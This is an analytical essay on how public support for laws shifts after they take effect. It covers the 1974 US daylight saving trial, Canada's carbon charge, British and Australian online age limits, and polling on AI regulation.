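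Anger is still worth measuring because it can do harm while it lasts. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) studied Covid vaccine mandates in Germany and the United States and found that reactance could make people less willing to get a flu jab or follow other Covid precautions. The economist Samuel Bowles and a colleague surveyed more than 3,000 Germans and found that strict climate rules could put off even people who favoured climate-friendly policy, according to the German science news service idw.

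Resistance does not always fade when a law takes effect. According to *When Consumption Regulations Backfire* (2020), conservatives used their phones more in cars after a law banned it, while liberals did not. In the phone experiment, by contrast, people facing a ban that was certain to take effect said they cared less about using a phone at the wheel. Drivers can break a real ban, and an average can hide a group that is moving in the opposite direction.

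Imagined policies also leave out what happens during the first year, such as queues, fines, and a payment system that fails or proves easy to use. The evidence from real schemes is less uniform. The *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions*, which covers British measures such as lower speed limits and pedestrianised streets, reports that some gained support or lost opponents after they started, but not in every social group. Most of these findings rest on limited data. None of the experiments tracks opinion long enough to detect a later decline like Gothenburg's.

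### Getting used to a bad rule

In the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, both groups read about the same policy, so the lower anger in the group that read it was already in force can't be evidence that the policy was good. The same process should make people angrier about a rule before it starts than afterwards, whether the rule is good or bad.

How much support grows once a rule is in force depends on why it grows. If people calm down because they begin to notice a rule's social benefits, a pointless rule should gain less support. But people can also rationalise a rule that has no benefits. Laurin describes this as "tricking yourself into thinking it's not quite so bad", and her earlier paper with Kay and Fitzsimons extends the idea to political regimes, which citizens may excuse for as long as they seem permanent. The three also think some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent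 for anyone to rationalise, such as a government taking over the arranging of all marriages.

In the traffic game, most players who could see that the toll cost them money turned against it, which is one check on this process. That check works when a rule visibly hurts a large share of voters, but it would do little if the costs were hidden, spread thinly or borne by a minority. It can also work against a useful rule. In the groups that got 40% back, support fell to half, even though the toll would have cut the group's total costs from 420 tokens a round to about 377 once everyone had settled on the right road.

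Polls taken before a law starts are no more neutral than polls taken afterward. In the speed-limit experiment, students with no restriction to think about fell between those who resented a possible limit and those who had accepted a certain one. Whether a law is worth keeping has to be judged on its effects, so the estimate of deaths prevented by New York's seat-belt law is evidence for the law, but its growing popularity is not.

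## Laws that lost support: year-round daylight saving time and Canada's carbon charge

Support can also fall after a law takes effect. In December 1973, 79% of Americans wanted daylight saving time all year round. The country switched to it on 6 January 1974, and by February support had fallen to 42%. Congress put the winter months back on standard time that October. Canada's federal charge on fuel lasted from 2019 to 2025. Rebates returned most of the money but did not make the charge popular, and the party that introduced it withdrew it.

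### Year-round daylight saving time in 1974

Daylight saving time sets clocks an hour ahead, which moves an hour of light from the morning to the evening. Under a 1966 law, most Americans observed it from spring to autumn. After Arab oil producers cut off supplies in 1973, President Nixon asked Congress on 8 November to extend it through the winter to save fuel. The extension took effect less than nine weeks later, as a trial due to end in April 1975. Nixon said it would bring "only a minimum of inconvenience" (Kennedy, 2026, *Why America’s Permanent Daylight Saving Time Experiment Failed*).

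Every major pollster found a majority in favour beforehand, and those that asked again found much less support. The Roper and Harris figures come from a Washington Post article quoted by the blog Daring Fireball (2021). The others come from Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago.

| Pollster and question | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
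| NORC: prefer daylight time all year to part of the year | 79% (Nov-Dec 1973) | |
| NORC: like being on daylight time now | | 42% (Feb 1974) |
| NORC: approve of daylight time all year, with "don't care" offered | 60% (Oct-Nov 1973) | 37% (Feb 1974, estimate), 45% (Mar-Apr 1974) |
| Roper: in favour | 73% | 30% (Feb-Mar 1974) |
| Harris: in favour, later "good idea" | 74% | 19% |
| Gallup: in favour, to help with the energy shortage | 57% | |

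The well-known fall in support from 79% to 42% compares answers to two different questions. In December, NORC asked people whether they would prefer to be on daylight time all year instead of part of it. In February, it asked how they felt about being on it now, and the 42% is probably the share who liked it very much or somewhat. Harris also seems to have changed its question, and 38% of its later respondents called the time change neither a good idea nor a bad one.

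*The Impact of the 1973-1974 Oil Embargo on the American Household* (Murray, Minor and colleagues, 1974), the report on NORC's surveys, gives the fairest comparison. Approval of year-round daylight time fell from 60% to 37%, and disapproval rose from 15% to 47%. The February figures are estimates, because NORC did not ask about approval that month. The researchers calculated them from answers to the like-or-dislike question, using a later survey that asked both. The 23-point fall is still very large, but it is well short of the 37 points in the usual account.

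The season explains some of the drop in approval. Approval was 50% in September and October 1973, while most of the country was still on summer time, and rose to 60% after the clocks went back and the evenings turned dark. By late March 1974 the mornings were lighter and approval had recovered to 45%, though this figure comes from only 249 interviews and has a margin of error of about six points. Early spring and early autumn have similar daylight, so those two periods are a good comparison. Between them, approval fell by about five points and disapproval rose from about 25% to 37%. The trial did lasting damage to support, but much less than the February polls suggest.

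NORC also asked people in the spring whether they had been in favour in December. Their answers resembled their current opinions, not the ones NORC had recorded in December. Stockholm's residents misremembered their earlier views of the congestion charge in the same way.

### Small savings and dark mornings

In October and November, 58% of people said there was nothing they would dislike about year-round daylight time. By spring, that share had fallen to 2%. About 70% of Americans got up by 7 am on winter workdays, and in January the sun rose at around 9 am in cities such as Detroit and Seattle. David Prerau, who studied the policy for the Department of Transportation, told the Sun Journal that people had thought about not having to change their clocks but not about four months of dark mornings.

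The energy saving was too small for people to notice. The department estimated that electricity use fell by about 0.75% in January and February, but it could not separate the effect on heating fuel or petrol from other changes that winter, such as lower speed limits and petrol shortages. A House committee put the saving at the equivalent of roughly 100,000 barrels of oil a day, but only 14,500 of those were oil. The largest part was coal, which was not in short supply. These estimates are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1974/10/05 HR16102 Daylight Savings Time* (1974), the White House file on the law that ended the winter trial. The share of people who named saving electricity as a benefit to the country fell from 40% before the change to 5% afterwards.

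Fear for schoolchildren did the most to reduce support for year-round daylight saving time. The share of people who thought the policy was bad for the country because children went to school in the dark rose from 7% to 50%. In Florida, eight children died in road accidents in the first weeks, compared with two in the same period a year earlier. The governor called a special session of the legislature to put the clocks back, but the legislature did not do so.

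The national figures were much less clear. Over the whole day, fewer school-age children were killed on the roads in both January and February than in the same months of 1973. In February more died between 6 and 9 am, but a decrease in the early evening offset this. The National Safety Council counted 20 deaths before sunrise, compared with 18 a year earlier, according to Washingtonian (2022). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Daylight Saving Time Study* (1975) found no special danger to children at any time of day, although it warned that the numbers were small and that the fuel shortage made the two winters hard to compare.

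Newspapers could name children who died on dark mornings, but no one could identify those saved by lighter evenings. Only 19% of people told NORC that children in their community had trouble getting to school safely, so most of those who worried must have learned of the danger from the news. The learning explanation therefore fits this case, with a qualification. People learned from experience that the mornings were dark, but they also came to believe from news reports that the policy was killing children, which the evidence did not establish.

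Van Wee and colleagues suggested that a new policy's drawbacks are usually easier to picture in advance than its benefits. In the autumn of 1973, the benefits of year-round daylight saving time were easier to picture. People had just lost an hour of evening light and could easily imagine getting it back, but very few had ever gone to work in the dark for a whole winter. Support then fell for the same reason that it rises for a toll, because people experienced the effects they had not been able to imagine.

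Getting used to the change evidently did little for public support, at least in the first weeks. Laurin's surveys found that people begin to rationalise a rule within days of its start, and she expects polls taken beforehand to overstate later opposition. The polls taken before year-round daylight saving time badly understated it. One possible reason is that nobody had to treat the change as permanent. Congress had described it as an experiment, and by early February members were already calling for repeal.

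### What Congress kept

In October 1974 Congress removed only the part of year-round daylight time that people disliked, although popular accounts describe the change as a repeal. NORC had asked those who disapproved which months they would prefer to spend on standard time, and November to February were the only months that a majority named. The Secretary of Transportation recommended standard time for those four months, and President Ford signed the bill on 5 October. Daylight time returned on 23 February 1975, two months earlier than under the 1966 law. That March, 51% of people viewed the eight-month arrangement favourably, nearly twice the share who viewed it unfavourably. American clocks have followed nearly the same calendar since 2007.

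In September 1941, 36% of Americans favoured year-round daylight time, according to Gallup. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, 57% wanted it for the duration of the war, and the government imposed it from 1942 to 1945. By 1947 support had fallen to 15%. The wartime question tied the policy to the war, so the drop from 57% partly reflects the end of the war. But 15% was also below the 40% who had favoured it in 1940, before anyone had lived with it. Murray and colleagues concluded that people liked the prospect of winter daylight time more than the experience of it.

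The idea returned in 2026, when the House of Representatives voted 308 to 117 on 14 July to make daylight time permanent (ABC News, *House passes bipartisan bill to make daylight saving time permanent*, 2026). President Trump supported the bill. Senators from rural areas and from states where children would walk to school in the dark opposed it (News From The States, *Time for change?*, 2026). By late October the Senate looked unlikely to act before the end of the year (PBS News, *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure*, 2026). A month later Senator Rick Scott of Florida called for a vote before Christmas (Political Wire, *Renewed Push to Make Daylight Savings Time Permanent*, 2026).

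Current polls have the same weakness as those of 1973. *Congress wants to party like it's 1974* (Hajela, 2026) reports that only 12% of American adults favour changing the clocks twice a year. AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system* reports that more people would choose year-round daylight time than year-round standard time. Americans under about 55 cannot remember the winter of 1974. After comparing several such polls, Monmouth University (2022) suggested that answers may depend on the time of year and on whether the question describes when the sun would shine. Polls would better predict how people would feel about year-round daylight time if they told respondents when the sun would rise in their own city in January.

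### British Columbia's carbon tax

A carbon tax charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases when it burns, so it raises the price of petrol and heating. British Columbia, a Canadian province, introduced one on 1 July 2008 at C$10 a tonne and raised it by C$5 a year until it reached C$30 in 2012. The province returned the revenue, mainly through cuts in income and business taxes.

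Most accounts of the tax say that, as in Stockholm, a majority opposed it around the start and a majority supported it a few years later. Support was lowest in the summer when world oil prices hit a record. Oil prices collapsed within months, so some of the recovery in support may have been relief at cheaper petrol. Measuring from that low point also makes the later rise look larger.

Politics probably helped. The New Democrats, the province's main opposition party, promised to "axe the tax" in the May 2009 election and lost. They later dropped the promise, and after taking office in 2017 they raised the tax. In Stockholm, too, a party that had fought the charge came to run it. The province had also frozen the rate at C$30 from 2012 until 2018, which gave people several years to get used to a single price.

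### The federal charge and its rebates

The federal government imposed its own carbon price in provinces that had none meeting its standard. The consumer charge took effect on 1 April 2019 in Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and New Brunswick, at C$20 a tonne, and later applied in other provinces too. The government returned about 90% of the money to households in payments based on family size, not fuel use, so a household that used less fuel than average could get back more than it paid.

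*Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the rebates increased support for carbon pricing. The researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the charge, as well as residents of Switzerland, the only other country with such a rebate. Many people in both countries did not know that the rebate existed, and those who did tended to underestimate it substantially. The rebates had not raised support for carbon pricing, "at least not yet", according to *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study.

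Governments paid the rebates in ways that were easy to miss. Canadians first received theirs as a credit on their annual income tax return, and the Swiss get theirs as a discount on health insurance premiums. But drivers saw the price of petrol every time they filled up. In 2019 Ontario's government, which opposed the charge, ordered petrol stations to put stickers on their pumps showing the cost of the charge but not the rebate.

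The earlier example of loss aversion shows why underestimating a rebate matters. Suppose a household pays C$500 a year in carbon charges and gets C$700 back, and losses count double. Before the scheme starts, the charge feels like a C$1,000 loss and the rebate like a C$700 gain, so the household opposes it. Once the scheme is the status quo, abolishing it would save C$500 but lose a rebate that now feels like C$1,400, so the household should want to keep it. But if the household believes the rebate is only C$200, losing it feels like losing C$400, less than the C$500 saved, so it wants the scheme abolished. The usual growth in support therefore depends on people noticing what they would lose.

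Telling people the true amount of their rebates may not be enough to raise support. Mildenberger and colleagues gave people individual figures in an experiment. Support rose modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada the information may have lowered it, especially among Conservative voters. The researchers found that in both countries people's beliefs about the rebates followed party loyalty more closely than any informed view of their own finances.

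In the laboratory traffic game, by contrast, players who learned their exact gains and losses voted accordingly. Those players had no party loyalties and no reason to doubt the figures, but Conservative voters in Saskatchewan were hearing from their provincial government and federal party that the charge made them poorer. Laurin and colleagues' work suggests that uncertainty about whether the charge would last was a further obstacle to support. Three provinces challenged it in court, and the Supreme Court of Canada did not uphold it until March 2021. Even then the Conservatives promised to abolish it, so people had little reason to accept it.

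Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), a Canadian research organisation, reported that the government planned to make the rebate more visible by posting cheques. From July 2022 Ottawa paid the rebate every three months. By then petrol prices had surged, and the charge was still rising every April. It reached C$80 a tonne in 2024, about 18 cents on a litre of petrol. Pierre Poilievre, who became Conservative leader in September 2022, made "axe the tax" his main slogan. In October 2023 the government exempted home heating oil for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces and showed the rest of the country that the rules could change under pressure.

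Mark Carney's Liberal government cancelled the consumer charge on 14 March 2025, the day he became prime minister. The charge ended on 1 April, four weeks before the Liberals won a general election. The carbon price on large industrial emitters stayed in force. British Columbia also ended its own consumer tax on 1 April, nearly seventeen years after it began. Any support the tax had regained there was not enough to keep it in place once the federal government no longer required it.

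British Columbia's carbon tax regained support, but the federal charge didn't. The clearest difference between them is how long the opposition parties fought them. British Columbia's opposition gave up after losing one election, while the federal Conservatives fought the charge for as long as it existed. The federal charge also rose much further and coincided with high inflation. Benefits that were hard to notice can't fully explain its failure, because British Columbia's income tax cuts were no easier to notice than a rebate. Annual increases alone can't explain it either, since British Columbia's rate also rose every year at first.

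The panel study appeared in January 2022, three years before the charge ended. It is good evidence that support did not grow in the early period, but it can't show how far support fell afterwards or whether the quarterly payments helped.

Switzerland still has its carbon tax, with rebates that date from 2008. In June 2021, after thirteen years of rebates, voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the rebates and the tax, which was then 96 francs a tonne. The vote doesn't show that they regretted the existing tax, only that they didn't want to expand it.

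### Laws that nobody surveyed again

The 1974 case is unusually well documented for a law that failed, partly by luck. In April 1973 NORC had begun a weekly national survey for federal agencies. That September, before Congress had passed anything, a Transportation Department official named Alan Pisarski had questions on daylight time added to it. Congress then ordered the department to report on the results. The wartime version ended without any such study. By 1947 year-round daylight time was no longer an issue, and polling organisations stopped asking about it for about 25 years.

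Researchers stop surveying opinion on most laws that fail quickly, because after a repeal there is no policy left to evaluate and money for another survey is hard to justify. Massachusetts in 1986 is an exception because Hingson and colleagues had already started a survey and wanted to know why it had mispredicted the vote. There is even less evidence on measures that never take effect. Volts, a newsletter on energy policy, mentions a carbon tax that would have returned its revenue to the public, which Washington state's voters heavily rejected in 2016.

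Repeals could distort the record of how support changes after laws take effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 contested laws take effect, and support rises by ten points for 50 of them and falls by ten points for the other 50. If governments repeal 30 of the laws that lost support before anyone runs a second survey, researchers will find 50 rises and 20 falls. They will report that support grew in 71% of cases, with an average gain of about four points across the 70 remaining laws, even though the average change across all 100 was zero.

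Missing repeals inflate the record, but they are unlikely to be the whole reason that support for road pricing rose in every study van Wee and colleagues found. Those nine studies cover only seven places. If support rises for 71% of the laws that researchers can see, the chance that it would rise in all seven places is about one in ten. For that chance to reach one half, 45 of the 50 unpopular laws would have to disappear before the second survey. Repeal is not that common. By November 1986, American voters had repealed two of 26 state seat-belt laws.

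Measures that never start are a more serious gap, because there are probably many more of them and nobody knows which way opinion would have gone. Politicians presumably drop schemes they expect to work badly more often than ones they expect to work well. If so, the published studies describe the better schemes, and a city or country with a poor one should not expect the same growth in support. But politicians also drop good schemes when opposition is strongest, and Stockholm's charge would have lost a referendum in 2005.

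Surveys that stop too early also miss later drops in support, as the Swedish road-pricing studies did. The Canadian panel stopped before the campaign that ended the carbon charge.

Newspapers have the opposite bias, since a failed law makes a better story than one people got used to. Both Kennedy and the Sun Journal recount how approval fell from 79% to 42%, but neither mentions that it had partly recovered by April 1974.

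## Online age limits in Britain and Australia

Two recent laws on internet use each started with the support of about four in five adults, whereas all four congestion charges started with only minority support. Britain has required age checks on websites with pornography and other harmful material since 25 July 2025, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media since 10 December 2025. Support for both laws has changed little since they took effect, although most Britons doubt that the checks work and most Australian teenagers still use the platforms.

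### Britain's age checks

Britain's online age checks are part of the Online Safety Act. To get into a site, a visitor may have to show photo ID, give credit card details or let software estimate their age from a picture of their face. The polling company YouGov asked about the checks the day before they took effect, six days after, and about eight months after. The percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who answered "don't know".

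| YouGov survey | 24 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Eight months on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the age checks | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Think they will keep under-18s from pornography | 34% | 24% | 31% |

YouGov gives the last figure as 31% in its summary and 28% in its text. Either way, both support and belief that the checks would work partly recovered.

Changed wording may account for some of the 11-point dip. YouGov asked about "pornography websites" before the rules took effect and about websites that "may contain pornographic material" afterwards. The second phrase could cover a general site such as Reddit, and someone who wants checks on pornography sites may not want them there. Eight months later, after critics had attacked its questions, YouGov tried several versions and found support of between 75% and 79%. All of these used the broader description, so they don't show how much support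 the narrower one would have received. YouGov attributes the dip to media coverage of the new law.

People who had encountered an age check were less supportive of the rules. Eight months on, 34% of Britons had encountered one, and 63% of them supported the rules, which implies support of about 81% among everyone else. Part of the gap arises because men are less favourable than women (63% against 88%) and more likely to visit pornography sites. Among men alone, support was 57% for those who had encountered a check and about 69% for those who hadn't. The poll can't show that encountering a check reduced support, since regular visitors to these sites had more reason to dislike the idea from the start. The least favourable group was Generation Z men, the youngest in the survey, who split 46% to 43%. Two-thirds of them had encountered a check.

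### Proof of age, VPNs and the petition

More people support the checks than say they would go through one. In Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness*, a survey of 2,196 people in the first week of August 2025, 69% supported checks on platforms that may host pornography or material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. However, 48% said they would be likely to submit proof of age to get into a website, and 14% said they would be likely to do so for a pornography site.

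The 14% is a share of all respondents, including the 40% who said they never used pornography sites, according to the charts in Ipsos' *Online Safety Act* (2025). Of the rest, about 23% would probably prove their age and 60% probably wouldn't. Many people therefore supported a check they never expected to face, and most of those who might face it expected to refuse. Ipsos also found that 61% thought the Act would lead to people's personal data being compromised, which helps explain the reluctance.

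Some people got round the checks with a VPN (virtual private network), software that hides a user's location so that websites can't tell they are in Britain. Within days, VPN apps were the most downloaded on Apple's App Store in the UK. In the Ipsos survey, 22% of people said they had got a VPN since the Act was announced or had thought about it.

Evasion on this scale did not turn the public against the law. In August 2025, 69% backed the checks, and the same share thought children would find it easy to get round the safeguards. Eight months after the checks began, YouGov found that half of Britons wanted to ban under-18s from using VPNs, while 18% thought they should be allowed to. In terms of the thermostatic model, the public's relative preference was still for more regulation.

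More than 550,000 people signed a petition to Parliament against the Act, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the law. That is roughly 1% of the country's adults, about the same proportion as the valid signatures that forced a binding vote on the Massachusetts seat-belt law in 1986. The British petition led to a parliamentary debate in December 2025, and the law did not change. A referendum would probably not have repealed it as the Massachusetts vote did, since the British checks polled 8 to 19 points higher than the Massachusetts law did before its repeal, but nobody can be sure how firm that support is.

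### Australia's account ban

The Australian law requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face none. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the law covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. Children can still watch videos on some of them without logging in.

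Australia's Parliament passed its under-16 social media ban in barely a week in November 2024. A YouGov poll that month found 77% of Australians in favour, according to *Under-16 social media ban supported by 77% as economic sentiment lifts*. In the week the ban took effect, 79% of 1,598 adults supported it, according to Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids*. Support ranged from 72% among 18-to-24-year-olds to 87% among people aged 65 or over. It was above 70% among supporters of Labor, the Liberals, the Nationals and the Greens, so none of these parties had an obvious reason to campaign for repeal, as the Canadian Conservatives did with the carbon charge.

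The polls that compare opinion before and after the age limit took effect cover narrower groups than all adults. The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit based in Washington, had Ipsos survey about 2,000 Australian parents and children in October 2025 and again in March and April 2026 (FOSI (2026)). TikTok, one of the restricted platforms, helped pay for the research. The table's figures for this survey come from Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia's social media age minimum*. The regulator's evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), follows the same 803 families with children aged 10 to 15. Pureprofile, a research company, questioned a mixture of parents, teachers and young people for *Most under-16s still use banned social media platforms six months in* (2026).

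| Who answered | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Parents (eSafety) | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Parents (FOSI) | 65% | 66% |
| Children aged 10 to 17 (FOSI) | 38% | 43% |
| Parents, teachers and young people (Pureprofile) | 73% | 76% |

Parents' views hardly moved in either survey. Opposition among parents in the regulator's survey was also stable, at 23.1% before and 21.1% after, and the rest took neither side. The other two rows show rises in support, which some have taken as evidence that the ban is becoming more popular. Swan and Gossling (2026) cited Pureprofile when they wrote in *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, a report for the Sydney Morning Herald, that the policy "keeps getting more popular". But Pureprofile's three-point rise is within the margin of error for samples of about a thousand. If about half of FOSI's respondents were children, the five-point rise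 among them is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce. Some of those children were also 16 or 17 and could keep their accounts.

A later survey found higher support, at 88%, among 726 parents in Western Australia (Xinhua, *Parents back Australia's under-16 social media ban despite daily use*, 2026). Their children were aged 8 or under, so most of these families had not yet argued over social media. The survey is not evidence that support has risen since the ban began.

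The young people whom the ban restricts support it least. About three months after the ban began, the education company Year13 surveyed 1,077 Australians aged 12 to 24, and 47% supported it while 31% opposed it. Among those aged 12 to 15, just over half disapproved (Dudley-Nicholson, in *More young people like social media ban than oppose it*). In a university survey in February 2026, 45% of 13-to-15-year-olds said they had mixed feelings, according to ThePrint. The regulator did not ask children whether they supported the rules, either before or after they took effect, so the best panel has no data on support among the people most affected.

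Before the law took effect, 44% of children surveyed expected it to affect them badly, 19% expected a good effect and 29% expected none. Three months in, 20% reported a bad effect, 12% a good one and 65% none. Drivers in Stockholm and Gothenburg had also expected worse effects than they experienced. In Australia, however, the burden was lighter than expected mainly because many children never lost their accounts. In a survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that opposes copying the ban, 32% of children who had used the restricted platforms reported a bad effect and 22% a good one.

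### How many children are still on the platforms

In the regulator's panel, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About 70% of those who had an account before the ban still had one three months later. The share who had used any of the platforms in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. This last measure understates the law's effect because it includes watching YouTube without an account, which the law permits.

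Other studies also found that most under-16s were still there:

- Researchers led by the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)).
- In July 2026, 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created an account since the ban began. They spent about as much time on social media each day as a similar group had in early 2024 (Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026)).
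- By August 2026, use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat was rising among children whose parents had installed the monitoring app Qustodio, according to CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026).

Most of these children did not need a clever workaround to keep their accounts. When eSafety asked those who still had accounts how they had kept them, 50% said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account already listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN. About 11% had help from a parent, like the 14-year-old in Swan and Gossling's report who lost his Snapchat account and got it back in seconds by having his mother scan her face.

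Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, has said she was "not really keen" on the ban when politicians first discussed it, and called the law "very thin scaffolding". By June 2026 her office was investigating five platforms but had fined none, because it has to prove systematic failures in court.

### Why support survived

Many Australians believe the ban is working. A month after it began, 59% of adults told YouGov that it had been effective so far, and 62% of Year13's young respondents agreed two months later. In the FOSI survey, 62% of parents and 58% of children thought the ban was helping children's mental health. The regulator's panel showed no change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing over nearly the same months. People may be noticing benefits that the panel's questions didn't capture, or giving the answer they hope is true.

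It is also hard to see whether the ban is working. Anyone who walked into a smoky Dutch bar could see that the smoking ban was failing, but a teenager's Snapchat account is visible mainly to other teenagers. In the regulator's panel, a third of the parents whose children had used social media in the past month did not know it, up from 23% before the ban. These parents cannot learn from their own experience that the ban has not kept their children off social media. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had stopped it.

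That can't explain Britain, where even among supporters of the age checks, 54% told YouGov that the checks would be ineffective. Somewhat similarly, support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose even among residents who saw no effect on traffic. Britons may think imperfect checks are better than none, or may want the law to state that children shouldn't see pornography whether or not it stops them. The polls don't distinguish between these reasons. Australians' answers point towards the first, since 95% told YouGov in January 2026 that the ban needed further action or refinement, and 56% thought stricter enforcement and age verification would make it more effective.

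Another reason is that most supporters give up nothing. In June 2026, 69% of British adults backed a law requiring platforms to use age checks to ban under-16s from social media. Support fell to 50% if everyone in the country would have to upload an ID or credit card, and to 48% if the law also meant a total ban on VPNs (Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s, though support softens* (2026)). Yet when YouGov told people that all visitors to adult sites would have to verify their age, support was no lower than before. This is probably because fewer people expected the adult-site checks to affect them. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 40% said they never used pornography sites, but only 6% said they never used social media. Naming an ID or a credit card may also have lowered support by making the requirement easier to picture.

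Support started high, so it had little room to grow as much as it did after the congestion charges. If 80% of people already support a rule, support can rise by at most 20 points, and the remaining opponents are likely to be the ones who mind it most. But this is only part of the explanation. About a third of Australian parents did not support the ban when it began, and hardly any of them had started supporting it three or four months later, whereas many people came to support Stockholm's charge and New Zealand's smoke-free law in about that time.

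The more likely reason is that the ban had not really started for many Australian families. It took effect in December 2025, but two-thirds of children said it had made no difference to them. People can't get used to a change that hasn't reached them, so status quo bias would have had little effect. Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project were also challenging the law in the High Court, which put its future in some doubt and should have weakened any tendency to rationalise it.

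Beliefs about what other families do changed faster than support for the law. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought children without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%. Foucart's argument about smoky and smoke-free pubs applies here, since a child loses less by staying off Snapchat if friends are off it too. One child in the panel said the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". eSafety cautions that publicity may have caused these changes, because so few children had lost their accounts.

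If the regulator does force the platforms to check ages properly, many of the children who reported no effect will lose accounts they have had for years, and their parents will see the rule's drawbacks. Support could dip then, as it did in Sweden when congestion charges rose.

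## Support for AI rules before and after they take effect

Most proposals to regulate AI companies are popular before they become law, as the British and Australian age limits were. The question of whether an unpopular law gains support therefore applies to only some AI rules, mainly those that would burden the public. Several AI laws already bind companies in Europe, South Korea and the United States, but no pollster appears to have published results from asking the same question before and after any of them took effect.

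### The popular proposals

The largest set of figures comes from the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), a University of Maryland series on policies taken mostly from bills in Congress. Two more recent surveys are AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *AI Toplines* (2026) is sponsored by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that, according to Time, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre.

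The percentages are shares of everyone asked, including people who were unsure.

| Pollster | What people judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | A federal body that would "try to anticipate potential problems" with new AI programs and enforce rules | 80% |
| Harris, in MediaPost | A bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74% |
| Program for Public Consultation | New AI programs that decide such things as loans or job applications must first pass a government-designed test | 78% |
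| Program for Public Consultation | The government may audit such programs already in use | 74% |
| AIPI | Companies building the most powerful AI must run safety tests before release | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |
| AP-NORC | It is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | about 80% |

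Democrats and Republicans differ little on most of these. Nationally, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the federal agency. In 39 states and congressional districts with close races, overall support for it ranged from 75% to 83%.

The Program for Public Consultation chose questions about policies that majorities of both parties had favoured in earlier surveys, so its figures describe the more popular AI policies. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports lower support for regulating AI, at 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. None of the questions in the table was specifically about a right to deal with a person instead of a program, and the question about human control is much broader.

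People agree less about who should regulate AI. In December 2025, Fox News found voters split between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), so 61% chose some part of government. AIPI found a similar share in June 2026 when it asked people to choose between government and companies: 62% wanted the federal government to set safety standards, and 24% wanted companies to set their own. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* adds that people trust neither tech companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own.

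People in other countries also want rules. In a seven-country experiment, people compared AI policies with different features, and they generally preferred safety to innovation and regulation by public bodies to self-regulation by companies. The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

### Questions that name a cost

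Almost all the drawbacks of AI regulation that pollsters mention would fall on companies or the country. AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters 25 questions about AI, many with an argument on each side. The arguments against regulation included red tape, slower innovation, too much government control, lost competitiveness and compliance costs for companies, but none was a cost that respondents would pay directly.

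Most people still support AI rules when the rules might slow AI development. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 9% opposed safety standards that would slow AI down. But the size of the majority depends a good deal on the wording. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, from March 2025, found only 62% support for "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", and 20% for fewer rules.

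Gallup surveyed all adults and Change Research surveyed voters, but that difference seems unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Gallup asked about maintaining and reducing rules, as if they already existed, while Change Research asked about strict rules. Status quo bias would raise support in Gallup's poll, just as people in experiments by Granulo and colleagues were less angry about policies already in force. But Gallup also mentioned data security, and the word "strict" may have put some people off, so the comparison can't show how much each difference in wording mattered.

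AIPI's survey gives a cleaner measure of wording because the same people answered every question. Each of the following proposals came with one argument for and one against:

- 59% supported letting government experts test the most advanced models before release.
- 65% supported a formal safety review before release.
- 71% supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release.

These policies are similar, and support rose by 12 points between the first and the last. Part of the difference may be real, since people may prefer companies to do the testing under a legal duty. But a ten-point gap between two pollsters or two years doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

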